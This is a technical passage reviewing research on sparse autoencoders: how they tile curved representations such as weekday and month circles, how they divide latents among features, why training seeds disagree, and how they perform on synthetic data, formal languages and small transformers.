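
The axis code is perfect with only four latents, but the sparsity penalty pushes training toward codes with more. The axis code's latent values add up to |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which averages 4/π, or about 1.27. Any exact code for a point at distance one needs a sum of at least 1, and the sum is exactly 1 only if a single latent lies in exactly that point's direction. Finer tiles bring the average closer to 1, which lowers the penalty.

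An SAE doesn't even have to accept any error to get this benefit. If N is at least 4 and the two latents on either side of a point are both active, they can rebuild the point exactly, and the mean sum of their values is

(N/π) tan(π/N)

This equals 4/π for N = 4, 1.05 for N = 8 and 1.01 for N = 16. Increasing the number of latents from 4 to 8 achieves about 80% of the possible reduction.

Some SAEs instead add a fixed penalty to the loss for each active latent. The axis code has two active latents at almost every point on the circle and tiling needs only one, so tiling avoids one penalty but adds an error of π²/(3N²), where N is the number of latents tiling the circle. With a penalty of 0.01 per active latent, tiling gives a lower total loss when N is more than about 18. In a TopK SAE, using one fewer active latent on the circle frees one for something else.

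The saving is larger in higher dimensions. On a unit sphere in eight dimensions, the axis code has 16 latents and a mean sum of 2.33, while very fine tiling would bring the sum close to 1. Tiling that sphere finely would take an enormous number of latents, so the loss can keep falling slowly over a wide range of dictionary sizes.

A ReLU encoder can't compute all of these codes. A ReLU latent's value falls to zero at the edge of its arc, so neighbouring arcs have to overlap. If they only touched, the reconstruction would be zero where they met. ReLU latents also can't produce the exact two-neighbour code for N above 4, because each latent's value would need a sharp bend at the centre of its arc. JumpReLU latents output zero below a threshold and their full value above it, so they can switch on abruptly and produce the code with one active latent.

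### Dividing latents between common and rare features

A real SAE has to represent many features, and a latent that refines a circle is no longer available for a feature that the dictionary lacks. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model this choice by adapting Ari Brill's 2024 model of how neural networks divide their capacity. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Real SAEs violate both assumptions, as they acknowledge, but the assumptions let the total loss split into separate parts:

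total loss = p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

Here pᵢ is how often feature i is present, nᵢ is the number of latents given to it, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the remaining loss when the feature is present. The nᵢ add up to the dictionary size N, and training is assumed to find the division of latents with the lowest total loss.

If every feature is a single direction that is either on or off, one latent is enough for each feature. The best dictionary with N latents then covers the N most common features, and each additional latent covers one more.

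For manifolds, Michaud and colleagues suppose that the loss falls gradually, as L(n) = n^(−β). They number the features from the most common to the rarest and suppose that pᵢ falls as i^(−(1+α)). A large β means that a few latents are enough for each manifold, and a large α means that rare features are very rare. At the best division, moving a latent from one feature to another can't lower the loss, so pᵢnᵢ^(−(1+β)) must be equal for all the features that have latents. It follows that

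nᵢ ∝ i^(−(1+α)/(1+β))

If β is greater than α, the exponent is between 0 and −1 and the number of features found grows in proportion to N, so a dictionary ten times as large finds about ten times as many. If β is less than α, the most common features keep a fixed share of the dictionary as it grows, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, the most common feature takes up about a third of a very large dictionary, and a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many features.

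Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case with many on-or-off features and just one manifold, which was the most common feature. With α = 0.5 and β far below it, a dictionary of 100 million latents learned only 3 million features. Nearly all the other latents went to the manifold.

The counts for circles and surfaces suggest which manifolds could take most of a dictionary's latents. When n latents tile a d-dimensional surface, the removable part of the loss falls as n^(−2/d), which suggests that β is about 2/d once the tiles are fine. If α = 0.5, β is below α only for surfaces of more than four dimensions. For a circle, β is about 2, so a large dictionary might well give a circle dozens of latents, but by this estimate circles alone would not take most of the dictionary.

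### What the experiments established

Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial manifolds to measure how the loss changes with the number of latents. ReLU SAEs trained on a circle tiled it, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. On higher-dimensional spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. For spheres of six to eight dimensions, the measured β was about 0.05, well below the 0.25 or more expected from the 2/d rule. Part of the difference is probably because they fitted the whole loss, which includes a sparsity penalty that can't fall to zero.

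The result changed when the points also varied in length, between 0.5 and 2. The loss then stopped improving at about 2d latents, the size of the axis code, where d is the number of dimensions of the space. The same happened with JumpReLU SAEs. Since features in real networks seem to vary in strength, Michaud and colleagues regard this as probably the strongest argument against manifolds taking up most of the latents in large dictionaries.

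However, the plateau may come from the encoder. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active when the dot product with its encoder direction passes a fixed threshold. If a latent's threshold makes it cover 10° on either side of its direction at radius 1, it covers about 60° on either side at radius 2 and is never active at radius 0.5. Only a threshold of zero covers the same arc at every radius, and that arc is half the circle, as in the axis code. A TopK encoder avoids this problem because it compares latents with one another, and doubling the length of the vector doesn't change which dot product is largest. The saving from tiling doesn't depend on length either. A TopK SAE should therefore be able to tile a ring of varying radius, but the experiments didn't include one.

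Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of tiling in SAEs trained on real networks. If many latents tile a low-dimensional manifold, each should have a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. Few latents did in Gemma Scope SAEs for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97. Michaud and colleagues examined those latents in one SAE with about 262,000 latents and found that the neighbours had never been active in over 250 million tokens. Many of the latents that were active responded to single digits or letters, so they guess that these latents may be the remains of an abandoned tiling.

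A meaningful fraction of latents had very close neighbours in an SAE with 7,680 latents trained on Inception-v1, an image classifier. Those could be tiles, or they could be duplicates, since a penalty on the sum of the latents' values doesn't discourage splitting one latent into two identical ones.

This is a fairly weak test for tiling. Neighbouring latents on an evenly tiled circle reach a similarity of 0.97 only when the circle has about 26 of them, and a high-dimensional surface can have many latents that are all far apart. The Gemma Scope result is evidence against very fine tiling of circles, but it doesn't rule out circles with ten latents each.

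It is also not known whether α is greater than β in real networks, and Michaud and colleagues leave the question open. In two Gemma Scope SAEs, latent frequency fell as a power of rank, with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, which they read as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model the exponent is −(1+α), so these values would seem to make α negative and put the SAEs in the regime where new latents find new features. Neither reading is strong evidence, because latents that split, merge or tile features don't have the same frequencies as the features themselves. A more speculative estimate, based on how language models improve with size, puts α between 0.07 and 0.34.

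### Where the argument could fail

The argument for expecting many latents per variable needs a curved variable, one-dimensional latents, a reward for sparsity and a large dictionary.

A variable doesn't need many latents if its representation isn't curved. One that only changes the vector's length along a fixed direction needs one latent, or two if it can also be negative. A variable with only a few distinct values, such as the day of the week, doesn't need many either.

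Suppose instead that the dictionary's units could be planes, each with two coordinates that can take either sign. A circle would then need only one unit. If the penalty depended on the vector's length within the plane, it would equal 1 at every angle. The finest tiling can't go lower than that, so dividing the circle among more units wouldn't reduce it. The long list of latents therefore comes partly from the choice of unit, and doesn't show that the network itself uses many variables.

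If training doesn't reward sparsity, the axis code already minimizes the loss, so training doesn't favor tiling over it. A weak reward favors tiling only slightly, and less still if tiling adds error. When the penalty per active latent falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the number of latents needed for one-at-a-time tiling to beat the axis code rises from 18 to 181. All the usual SAEs reward sparsity, but how strongly depends on settings the researcher chooses.

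The size of the dictionary matters because extra latents are usually more useful for representing new features. With an ideal encoder and a penalty of λ = 0.1 on the sum of the latent values, going from four to eight latents on a circle lowers the loss by 0.022 each time the circle is present, or about 0.0055 per extra latent. Using a latent for a new on-or-off feature of size one lowers the loss by 0.9 each time that feature is present. The circle should therefore get four more latents only when the remaining features are about 165 times rarer than the circle. If frequencies fall as in the simulation, with α = 0.5, those features are about 30 times further down the ranking than the circle. The circle should get another eight latents only when the remaining features are about 1,700 times rarer than it is.

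A small dictionary would therefore use the axis code for most circles, while one with millions of latents could tile the common circles and still use most of its latents for new features. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found manifolds spread over many more latents than their dimensions require, but the latents showed the mixed pattern of dilution rather than clean tiling.

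## How SAEs represent curved variables in language models

Language models represent several everyday variables along curves, and SAEs trained on these models usually spread each curve over many more latents than it has dimensions. The clearest examples of such curves are the circles for days of the week and months of the year.

### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues give each flat cloud of activation vectors two scores to distinguish a circle from two ordinary features that happen to lie in the same plane. They use scores because real activations only approximately meet their definition of a feature that can't be split.

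The separability index is the mutual information between the two coordinates, minimized over rotations of the cloud. Despite the index's name, a high value means that the cloud is hard to separate. The index is zero for a round Gaussian cloud and high for a circle, where knowing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other. The mixture index is the largest share of the points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line. It is high for features that are never active together, since one coordinate is zero whenever the other is active. A circle should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

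To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar directions and reconstructed the activation vectors from one group at a time. In three of the 1,000 GPT-2 groups, the reconstructed vectors lay in order around a circle, one for days, one for months and one for years of the 20th century. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two scores. The shapes are closer to cones than to circles, because the circle's radius depends on an intensity represented along another dimension. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

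They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, which is about chance, so a model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it.

In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear probe that maps the activation vector at the word "Monday" to a point on a circle. They moved this point to the position of another day, set everything else in the vector to its average over all the prompts, and let the model finish its computation. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the point's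 angle.

The circle is therefore enough for the model to identify the day. The experiment doesn't show that the model normally relies on the circle alone, because averaging out the rest of the vector also removed any other copy of the day. Engels and colleagues did this deliberately, since such copies might have interfered with the intervention.

The plane found with the SAE worked nearly as well as the probe's. At layer 8 of Mistral, moving the point in the probe's plane left the new answer's logit 2.58 above the old one's on average, compared with 2.01 for the SAE's plane. The SAE's plane worked better when each plane was used at layer 6, a neighbouring layer. There the new answer led by 2.32 with the SAE's plane, while the old answer stayed very slightly ahead with the probe's. So the group of latents captured something the model uses, although no single latent did.

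Mistral represents times between the days of the week as well as the seven days themselves. For example, "very early on Monday" lies a little towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" a little towards Tuesday. A circle with only seven possible points wouldn't need many latents, but an SAE that reconstructs Mistral's vectors accurately also has to represent the positions in between.

### Sums of manifolds and compact capture

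To study how SAEs divide such curves, Bhalla and colleagues treat an activation vector as a sum of points on different manifolds, with only a few manifolds present in any one input. They use this model to give "capturing a manifold" a precise meaning, and don't claim that real networks fit it exactly.

Two dimensions matter for each manifold. One is the number of coordinates needed to say where a point lies on it, and the other is the number of dimensions that the manifold spans, k. A circle needs one coordinate but spans two dimensions. A helix also needs one and spans three. An SAE captures a manifold if some fixed group of at most k latents reconstructs every point m on it to within a small error ε:

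‖m − (z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₖdₖ)‖ ≤ ε

Here each d is a latent's direction, and each z is the latent's value at that point. Only the values change across the manifold.

The theorem guarantees compact capture only if, among other conditions, no two directions in the dictionary are too similar. This condition covers every pair, so two near-duplicate latents unrelated to the manifold are enough to violate it. The proof also replaces the SAE's encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, an algorithm that picks directions one at a time and recalculates all the values after each pick. A trained encoder may not select directions as well as this algorithm does.

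The limit of k latents rules out some codes that most people would call compact. Latent values can't be negative, so reaching every point of a circle centred on the origin takes at least three latents, for example with directions 120° apart. The axis code uses four, and both codes would fail the definition. Exceeding the limit therefore matters little unless an SAE uses clearly more than 2k latents.

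Bhalla and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They made 48 manifolds, six each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments, and placed them at random in 128 dimensions. Each of the two million training vectors was the sum of points on four manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, about four for every dimension the manifolds span, and allowed between 3 and 25 latents to be active at once.

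An SAE's score on a manifold was the share of the manifold's variance that a small set of its latents could reconstruct. These latents were chosen one at a time, each for how much of the manifold its direction explained. Two other measurements were the number of latents active on at least a tenth of the manifold's points and how widely each latent's active points were spread.

With very few active latents, the SAEs shattered the manifolds and used the same latents for unrelated manifolds. With somewhat more, a compact group of latents covered each manifold. With many, several redundant latents were active at every point (dilution). The capture score peaked at about four active latents, one for each manifold present. Even then, capture was only approximate, because specifying the positions of four points exactly takes about ten numbers on average. The groups of latents that tended to be active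 together were clearest with 8 to 16 active latents.

So SAEs can capture a manifold compactly, but only within a limited range of sparsity. That range presumably depends on how many manifolds each input contains, a number nobody knows for a real language model.

### The same test on Llama 3.1 8B

In their test on a real model, Bhalla and colleagues used 4,096-dimensional activation vectors from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote or collected text in which one variable changes at a time, such as "They are {age} years old." with 99 ages. The nine variables were colour, temperature, age, geographical position, day, year, formality, sentence length and political bias.

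They checked that five of these curves affect the model's output. For temperature, they moved the activation vector in small steps between the average vectors for neighbouring temperature ranges and recorded the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning". The probabilities changed smoothly. They tested a wider range of variables than Engels and colleagues did, but their intervention was less targeted because it moved the vector in all the main directions of variation at once.

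There were five types of SAE: standard (which penalizes the sum of the latent values), JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK (which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs), and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size). Each SAE had about 33,000 or 66,000 latents and was trained on 500 million tokens of text. Of the 25 SAEs with listed scores, the analysis kept only the 16 that explained more than 85% of the variance.

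On average, the SAEs did not capture the manifolds compactly. As Bhalla and colleagues added latents to the chosen group, the variance explained kept rising well past the number of dimensions the manifold spans before levelling off. They report that in the diluted regime, the latents often outnumber those dimensions by about ten to one. The rule against negative values would at most double the number of latents, so it can't explain the whole excess. But the published curve averages over all the manifolds and SAEs, so it doesn't show whether one type of SAE did better or whether some variables were captured almost compactly.

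Individual latents responded to limited parts of a curve. Goodfire's plain-language account of its study, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, gives two examples from the temperature curve. One latent is active at the cold end and is labeled "Cold weather and its effects", while another covers extreme heat. Both labels are accurate, but a reader could not learn from either one that the model represents temperature as one continuous variable.

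The latents for years followed a different pattern. In most SAEs, some latents responded to the last digit, and so were active once every ten years, while others represented the decade. Ten latents for last digits and ten for decades could identify every year in a century, while one latent per year would take a hundred. This pattern suggests that the latents reflect a real division in the variable, because the years lie on a helix, which combines a repeating coordinate with a steadily increasing one.

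Curvature may not explain all of the spreading across latents. The study lists temperature, age, formality and sentence length as lines, and political bias as a one-dimensional variable. A perfectly straight line would need only one or two latents. Either these lines bend substantially inside the model, or something else splits them up, such as latents that respond to particular words and digits.

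### What each type of SAE assumes

Part of the pattern comes from the encoder, which limits the shape of the region where a latent can be active. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) derives these shapes for the common types of SAE.

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can pick out a concept cleanly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. A TopK latent is active where its value is among the k largest. This region is a union of pyramids, so TopK SAEs suit concepts that differ in angle. They also use the same number of latents for every input, which amounts to assuming that every concept has the same number of dimensions.

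Hindupur and colleagues tested the first assumption on clusters of points in a plane, where each cluster stood for a concept. No flat boundary could isolate some of the clusters, because they were close to the origin and others were farther out. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 if a latent is active on all the points of a cluster and on no others. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reached an F1 of 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could isolate, but never more than 0.5 on one that it couldn't. The regions where TopK latents were active had more flexible shapes, but these latents still did poorly on clusters that no flat boundary could isolate.

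To test the second assumption, they made five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. The other SAE types could use more latents for larger clusters. A fixed k that suits a circle would therefore be too small for a feature with many more dimensions. A k large enough for that feature would leave spare latents on the circle, the condition that produced dilution in the artificial test.

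The effects of these assumptions can be seen in Llama. Bhalla and colleagues coloured the space around the days of the week by the most active latent, and found that TopK SAEs divided it by angle while standard SAEs divided it with flat boundaries. Two SAEs could thus represent the same circle differently without having found different variables.

Hindupur and colleagues also built SpaDE, an SAE whose latents respond to an activation vector's distance from a learned point instead of its projection onto a direction. It scored a perfect F1 on both kinds of cluster and had the most selective latents for object classes in an image model. But their artificial concepts never occurred together. Bhalla and colleagues prove that when an activation vector is the sum of points from two manifolds, a dictionary of learned points covers combinations, such as one day with one colour, and not the separate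 manifolds. On Llama, SpaDE explained only about 62% of the variance. Matching the shape of single concepts seems to have made sums of concepts harder to represent.

### Grouping latents by when they are active

If a curve's latents are scattered through a dictionary of 33,000, researchers have to find them before they can see the curve. With labelled data, they can look for latents that respond to a known variable such as temperature. Bhalla and colleagues wanted a method that would also find variables nobody had thought of.

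They record for each latent only whether it is active (s = 1) or not (s = −1), and fit an Ising model, which physicists first used for magnets, to these patterns:

P(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of latents and the second over single latents. The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if they are independent given the states of all the other latents.

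That last condition is why couplings are preferable to ordinary correlations. Suppose a latent for weekday names and a latent for month names both tend to be active in text about calendars, and a third latent marks such text. The first two latents are correlated, but the coupling between them is zero if the third accounts for the whole correlation.

The signs of the couplings should also distinguish the three regimes. Compact capture gives positive couplings, because the same latents are active all over the manifold. Shattering gives negative couplings, because each latent replaces the last along the curve. Dilution gives a mixture of both. The grouping step joins latents with strong couplings of either sign, then checks whether each group's activity varies in only a few dimensions.

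Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one latent is active given that another is) clearly separated the three variables. Correlation between latent values failed to separate them, as did similarity of direction, the measure Engels and colleagues had used.

Grouping latents by direction can miss that they represent the same variable. The latents of an axis code are perpendicular or opposite, and two tiles on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Engels and colleagues still found circles because their simpler grouping method links latents in chains. If a circle has many tiles, each one is similar to its neighbours, and the chain goes all the way round. With few tiles, or with compact capture, the chain breaks. They couldn't say whether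 GPT-2 has few interpretable curves or their method missed some, and this weakness makes the second possibility more likely.

The test covered only nine latents, and plain co-activation did about as well as the Ising model, so it doesn't show that the Ising model is worth using. The full procedure did recover groups for temperature, colours and political bias from one BatchTopK SAE without labels. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. The steering tests covered only variables chosen in advance, so it is unclear whether the language model uses the curve this group represents.

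Bhalla and colleagues call grouping latents afterwards a workaround. Many latents respond to several variables at once, which blurs the pattern of activity, and the groups can only be as good as the SAE's original division of the curve. Dilution, the regime they found in Llama, is the hardest case because its mixed couplings don't form clean groups. Goodfire also doubts that grouping latents afterwards is the most efficient way to find manifolds.

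### Why SAEs with different seeds disagree

SAE training starts from random weights, so different random seeds can produce different dictionaries. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison in which SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B with two different seeds shared only 30% of their latents. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds could explain this, because an SAE can tile a curve in many equally good ways. If so, the disagreement would be fairly harmless, but the 2026 studies give this explanation only limited support.

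In the largest of them, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, which differed only in their starting weights, on layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

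The unstable latents' directions occupied fewer dimensions than the stable latents' directions, and those dimensions were roughly the same in every SAE. This would be expected if the SAEs find the same region of activation space but divide it differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 features had their own directions and 20 shared a single plane. The features with their own directions reappeared almost every time, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

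However, the shared region in GPT-2 has far more dimensions than a circle. The unstable latents effectively occupied about 60% of the dimensions of the activation space, compared with 80% for the stable ones. A region with hundreds of dimensions could contain many small manifolds or none. The artificial features were also 20 separate directions rather than points on a curve. The SAEs failed to identify those directions, whereas a smooth circle has no correct set of tiles to find. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises in this way.

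Applying the explanation to circles raises another problem. A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°. If an SAE covers a circle with four evenly spaced latents, every direction in that plane is within 45° of one of them. Two SAEs could therefore divide the circle quite differently and still count as agreeing about every latent. Evenly tiled circles would add to the stable latents in this measurement, and only higher-dimensional surfaces could produce many unstable ones.

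The amount of disagreement also depends on the type of SAE, as these results from Gerasimov and colleagues show for about 60 active latents.

| SAE type | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on latent values | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

In experiments by Michaud and colleagues, ReLU SAEs tiled both circles and higher-dimensional spheres, so they have the same freedom to place their tiles differently. If that freedom were the main cause of unstable latents, we would expect more than 0.3% of their latents to be unstable. But ReLU SAEs also explain less of the variance, and may be leaving out the parts of the activation vector that have several equally good descriptions.

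In TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70m, a small language model, Lim and colleagues found that crowded latents, those with many close neighbours in their own dictionary, were more likely to reappear than isolated ones. Crowding predicted stability better than any of the other five statistics they tried. They had expected crowded latents to be the unstable ones, since a crowded region should leave room for rotation.

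Stable latents seem to be the same latents in both SAEs, at least when the SAEs saw their training data in the same order. Lim and colleagues compared when the latents were active, because a crowded latent might only be matching its closest neighbour in the other SAE. A stable latent and its best match had a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was 0.03 or less. If the two SAEs had tiled a curve with different offsets, many latents in one would have fallen between two latents in the other and been active together with both.

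Some disagreement is simply due to too little training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data from Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of latents with a strict one-to-one match in the reference rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction had nearly reached the reference level much earlier, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the latents have converged.

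More data leads to matching dictionaries only if there is a single best dictionary, which Ghosh and colleagues state as a condition of their convergence theorem. A smooth circle breaks this condition if one can tile it equally well from any starting angle, so some disagreement should remain after any amount of training. Some did remain in GPT-2, where the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

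Manifolds might explain part of that remainder, but the unstable latents don't look much like pieces of temperature or colour curves. They are active less often than stable latents, and 39% of their automatically written descriptions mention substrings, compared with 11% for stable latents. They also matter little to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for their lower activity, and removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction.

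The most direct evidence for the manifold explanation comes from Bhalla and colleagues, who compared different SAEs on the same known manifolds. The directions of individual latents matched poorly between SAEs, but their patterns of activity over each manifold matched well. However, the SAEs were of different types, so they would be expected to divide a curve differently regardless of seed. A proper test would make the same comparison between SAEs that differ only in their seed, and none of these studies includes one.

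## Tests in which the right features are known: synthetic mixtures, formal languages and Othello

When an SAE spreads a language model's temperature curve over many latents, researchers have no known correct dictionary to compare it with. They do have one if they build the activation vectors themselves, and they know which features to look for if they train a network on a task with exact rules, such as matching brackets or playing Othello. Synthetic vectors are also a useful control because SAEs fail in several ways even when every feature is a single direction, so a failure on a real network may not come from a distributed algorithm.

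### Mixtures of known directions

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) built 50-dimensional activation vectors from four features with perpendicular directions. Each feature was either absent or present with size one. The first was present in 25% of the vectors and each of the others in 5%. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all four features.

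They then made the second feature occur only together with the first, just as the word "short" always starts with S. The SAE still had a latent for the first feature, but this latent was no longer active when the second feature was present. The other latent's direction had become the sum of both features' directions.

The sparsity penalty explains the change. If each feature has its own latent, the latents' values add up to 2 when both features are present. One latent pointing halfway between the two features needs a value of only √2, about 1.41, and reconstructs the vector just as well. Merging lowers the sum of these two latents' values from 0.30 to 0.27, averaged over all the vectors in this experiment.

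Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and they found it in real SAEs too. In one Gemma Scope SAE, a latent that seems to mean "starts with S" isn't active on "short". A latent for the word "short" is active instead, and its direction includes a small component of the "starts with S" direction. Deleting the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but deleting it had no significant effect if they first removed the "starts with S" component from its direction.

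Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity didn't get rid of it. The reconstruction can still be perfect, but a person who labels an affected latent "starts with S" will be wrong about an unpredictable set of words.

When feature directions overlap, the activation vector may not determine how much of each feature is present. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified SAE with no offsets, no sparsity penalty and the same weights in the encoder and decoder. Even when this SAE's latents point exactly along the true features, their values can differ from the amounts present.

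In one example, the first of three features has a dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along a second dimension. If the true amounts are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE outputs 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature, which was the largest, now appears smaller than the first, and the third is recorded as absent. Amounts of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced exactly the same vector, so the network itself has lost the difference, and it seems unfair to blame the SAE for the error.

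The encoder causes part of the error in their other example. Three features point 120° apart, like the red, green and blue directions earlier, and are present in amounts of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE outputs 0.3, 0 and 0. A search for the best sparse code would find 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which reproduces the vector exactly and keeps the two largest features in the right order.

These errors disappear if features are so rare that two almost never occur together. Cui and colleagues prove that the true directions are then the only optimal solution, provided the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features, a number nobody knows in practice. They also claim, in a more general theorem, that the true directions stay optimal when there are extra latents, but this seems too strong. With the three colours, four latents along the two axes reconstruct every vector in the plane exactly, while the colour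 latents make errors whenever two colours are present. An SAE with one extra latent could therefore reach zero error without learning any of the colours.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) give a positive result in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. They assume that each activation vector is a weighted sum of a few features, with non-negative weights, and allow more features than dimensions. Their training method keeps adjusting each latent's offset so that the latent is active on a suitable share of the inputs, without penalizing the latents' values. They prove that a simplified version finds every feature if the data follow their model and meet some further conditions. On a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, a practical version traded off sparsity and reconstruction as well as the best existing methods, and its latents were more consistent between runs than those of TopK SAEs. The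 proof shows that SAE training can work in principle, but it assumes that each feature is one direction, so it can't show that a given network is a suitable case.

### New combinations of familiar features

An SAE could also do well on its training data and fail when familiar features occur in new combinations. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, using artificial features that again had one direction each. The smallest version has three features, two of which are present at a time. The training data pair the first with the second and the second with the third, and the test data pair the first with the third. The SAEs failed to recover the features in the new combinations.

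To test whether the encoder or the dictionary was at fault, Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the encoder with an algorithm that searches for a good sparse code for each vector separately. Given the true directions, the search worked at every size they tried, up to 10,000 features. The amounts it found had a correlation of at least 0.83 with the true ones, and a classifier using them was about 97% accurate on new combinations. When the search used the SAE's dictionary instead, it did hardly any better than the SAE's own encoder, because the dictionary's directions were wrong and no encoder could make up for that.

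This suggests that the single-pass encoder, the more familiar explanation, accounts for less of the failure, and that other ways of learning the dictionary are worth trying. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used an older method that alternates between searching for codes and improving the directions. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, ten of them active at a time, its correlation with the true features rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 training examples. The SAEs didn't catch up, however much data they had.

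The older method, however, recovers features less accurately as their number grows. With up to 500 features, it allowed 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the activation vectors. With 10,000 features, the correlation between the recovered features and the true ones fell to about 0.3. Language models presumably have far more features than that.

On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, the older method averaged 95.8%, a linear probe 95.6% and a TopK SAE 94.6%. These gaps are small, and none of the tasks withheld combinations of concepts, so the evidence for the main finding still comes from artificial data.

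These experiments involved no curved representations and no operations shared among neurons. An SAE's failure to find a variable in a real network is therefore weak evidence that the network distributes that variable. The network may represent it along a direction that the SAE never learned.

### Latents that correlate with grammar but do nothing

Formal languages are a step closer to real networks. The rules that generate the text are known exactly, but the network decides for itself how to represent them. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small transformers on three such languages:

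- Dyck-2, which consists of correctly matched brackets of two types
- Expr, which consists of arithmetic expressions with each operator written before its inputs
- English, a small fragment of English with subjects, verbs and objects

Each transformer had two blocks and 128-dimensional activation vectors, and over 99% of the strings it generated were valid. Menon and colleagues applied the SAEs to the vectors between the two blocks. They varied the number of latents from 128 to 1,024, how and how strongly they enforced sparsity, and which quantities they normalized (rescaled to a standard size).

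The SAEs were tested by passing their reconstructions to the second block and counting how many generated strings were still valid. The results for TopK SAEs, averaged over sizes and sparsity levels, depended heavily on the normalization.

| Language | Nothing normalized | Input only | Input and decoder, with an extra offset | Input and reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | 49.3% | 50.0% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
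| Expr | 99.9% | 99.8% | 69.1% | 0.0% |
| English | 92.5% | 80.8% | 50.1% | 0.4% |

SAEs with a penalty on the latent values did much worse. Their best average was 33% on Expr, and they never passed 1.2% on the other two languages. Someone who tried only one of these settings could easily have concluded that the transformers had no sparse features.

Some of the TopK SAEs' latents did make sense. In Dyck-2, one latent was active when more than a certain number of brackets were open. Completing a string in Expr requires tracking how many more expressions are needed, and one latent was active exactly when that number was one. In English, there were latents for each part of speech.

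Menon and colleagues then set these latents to fixed values while the model generated text. If the Expr model relied on its latent for "one more expression needed", setting that latent to its maximum should make the model stop after one expression. In their examples, the model needed four, one, two and eight more expressions, and it produced exactly that many whether they set the latent to its maximum, to zero or to the negative of its maximum. Changing the adjective latent in English also had essentially no visible effect on the mix of parts of speech or on how many sentences were grammatical.

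The second block received only the SAE decoder's output, so the information it needed for a correct count must have come through other latents. It may have computed the count from several latents that encode it jointly, or recomputed it from latents that identify the individual symbols. The latent with the best label was therefore not necessary to the algorithm, and may not have been part of it at all.

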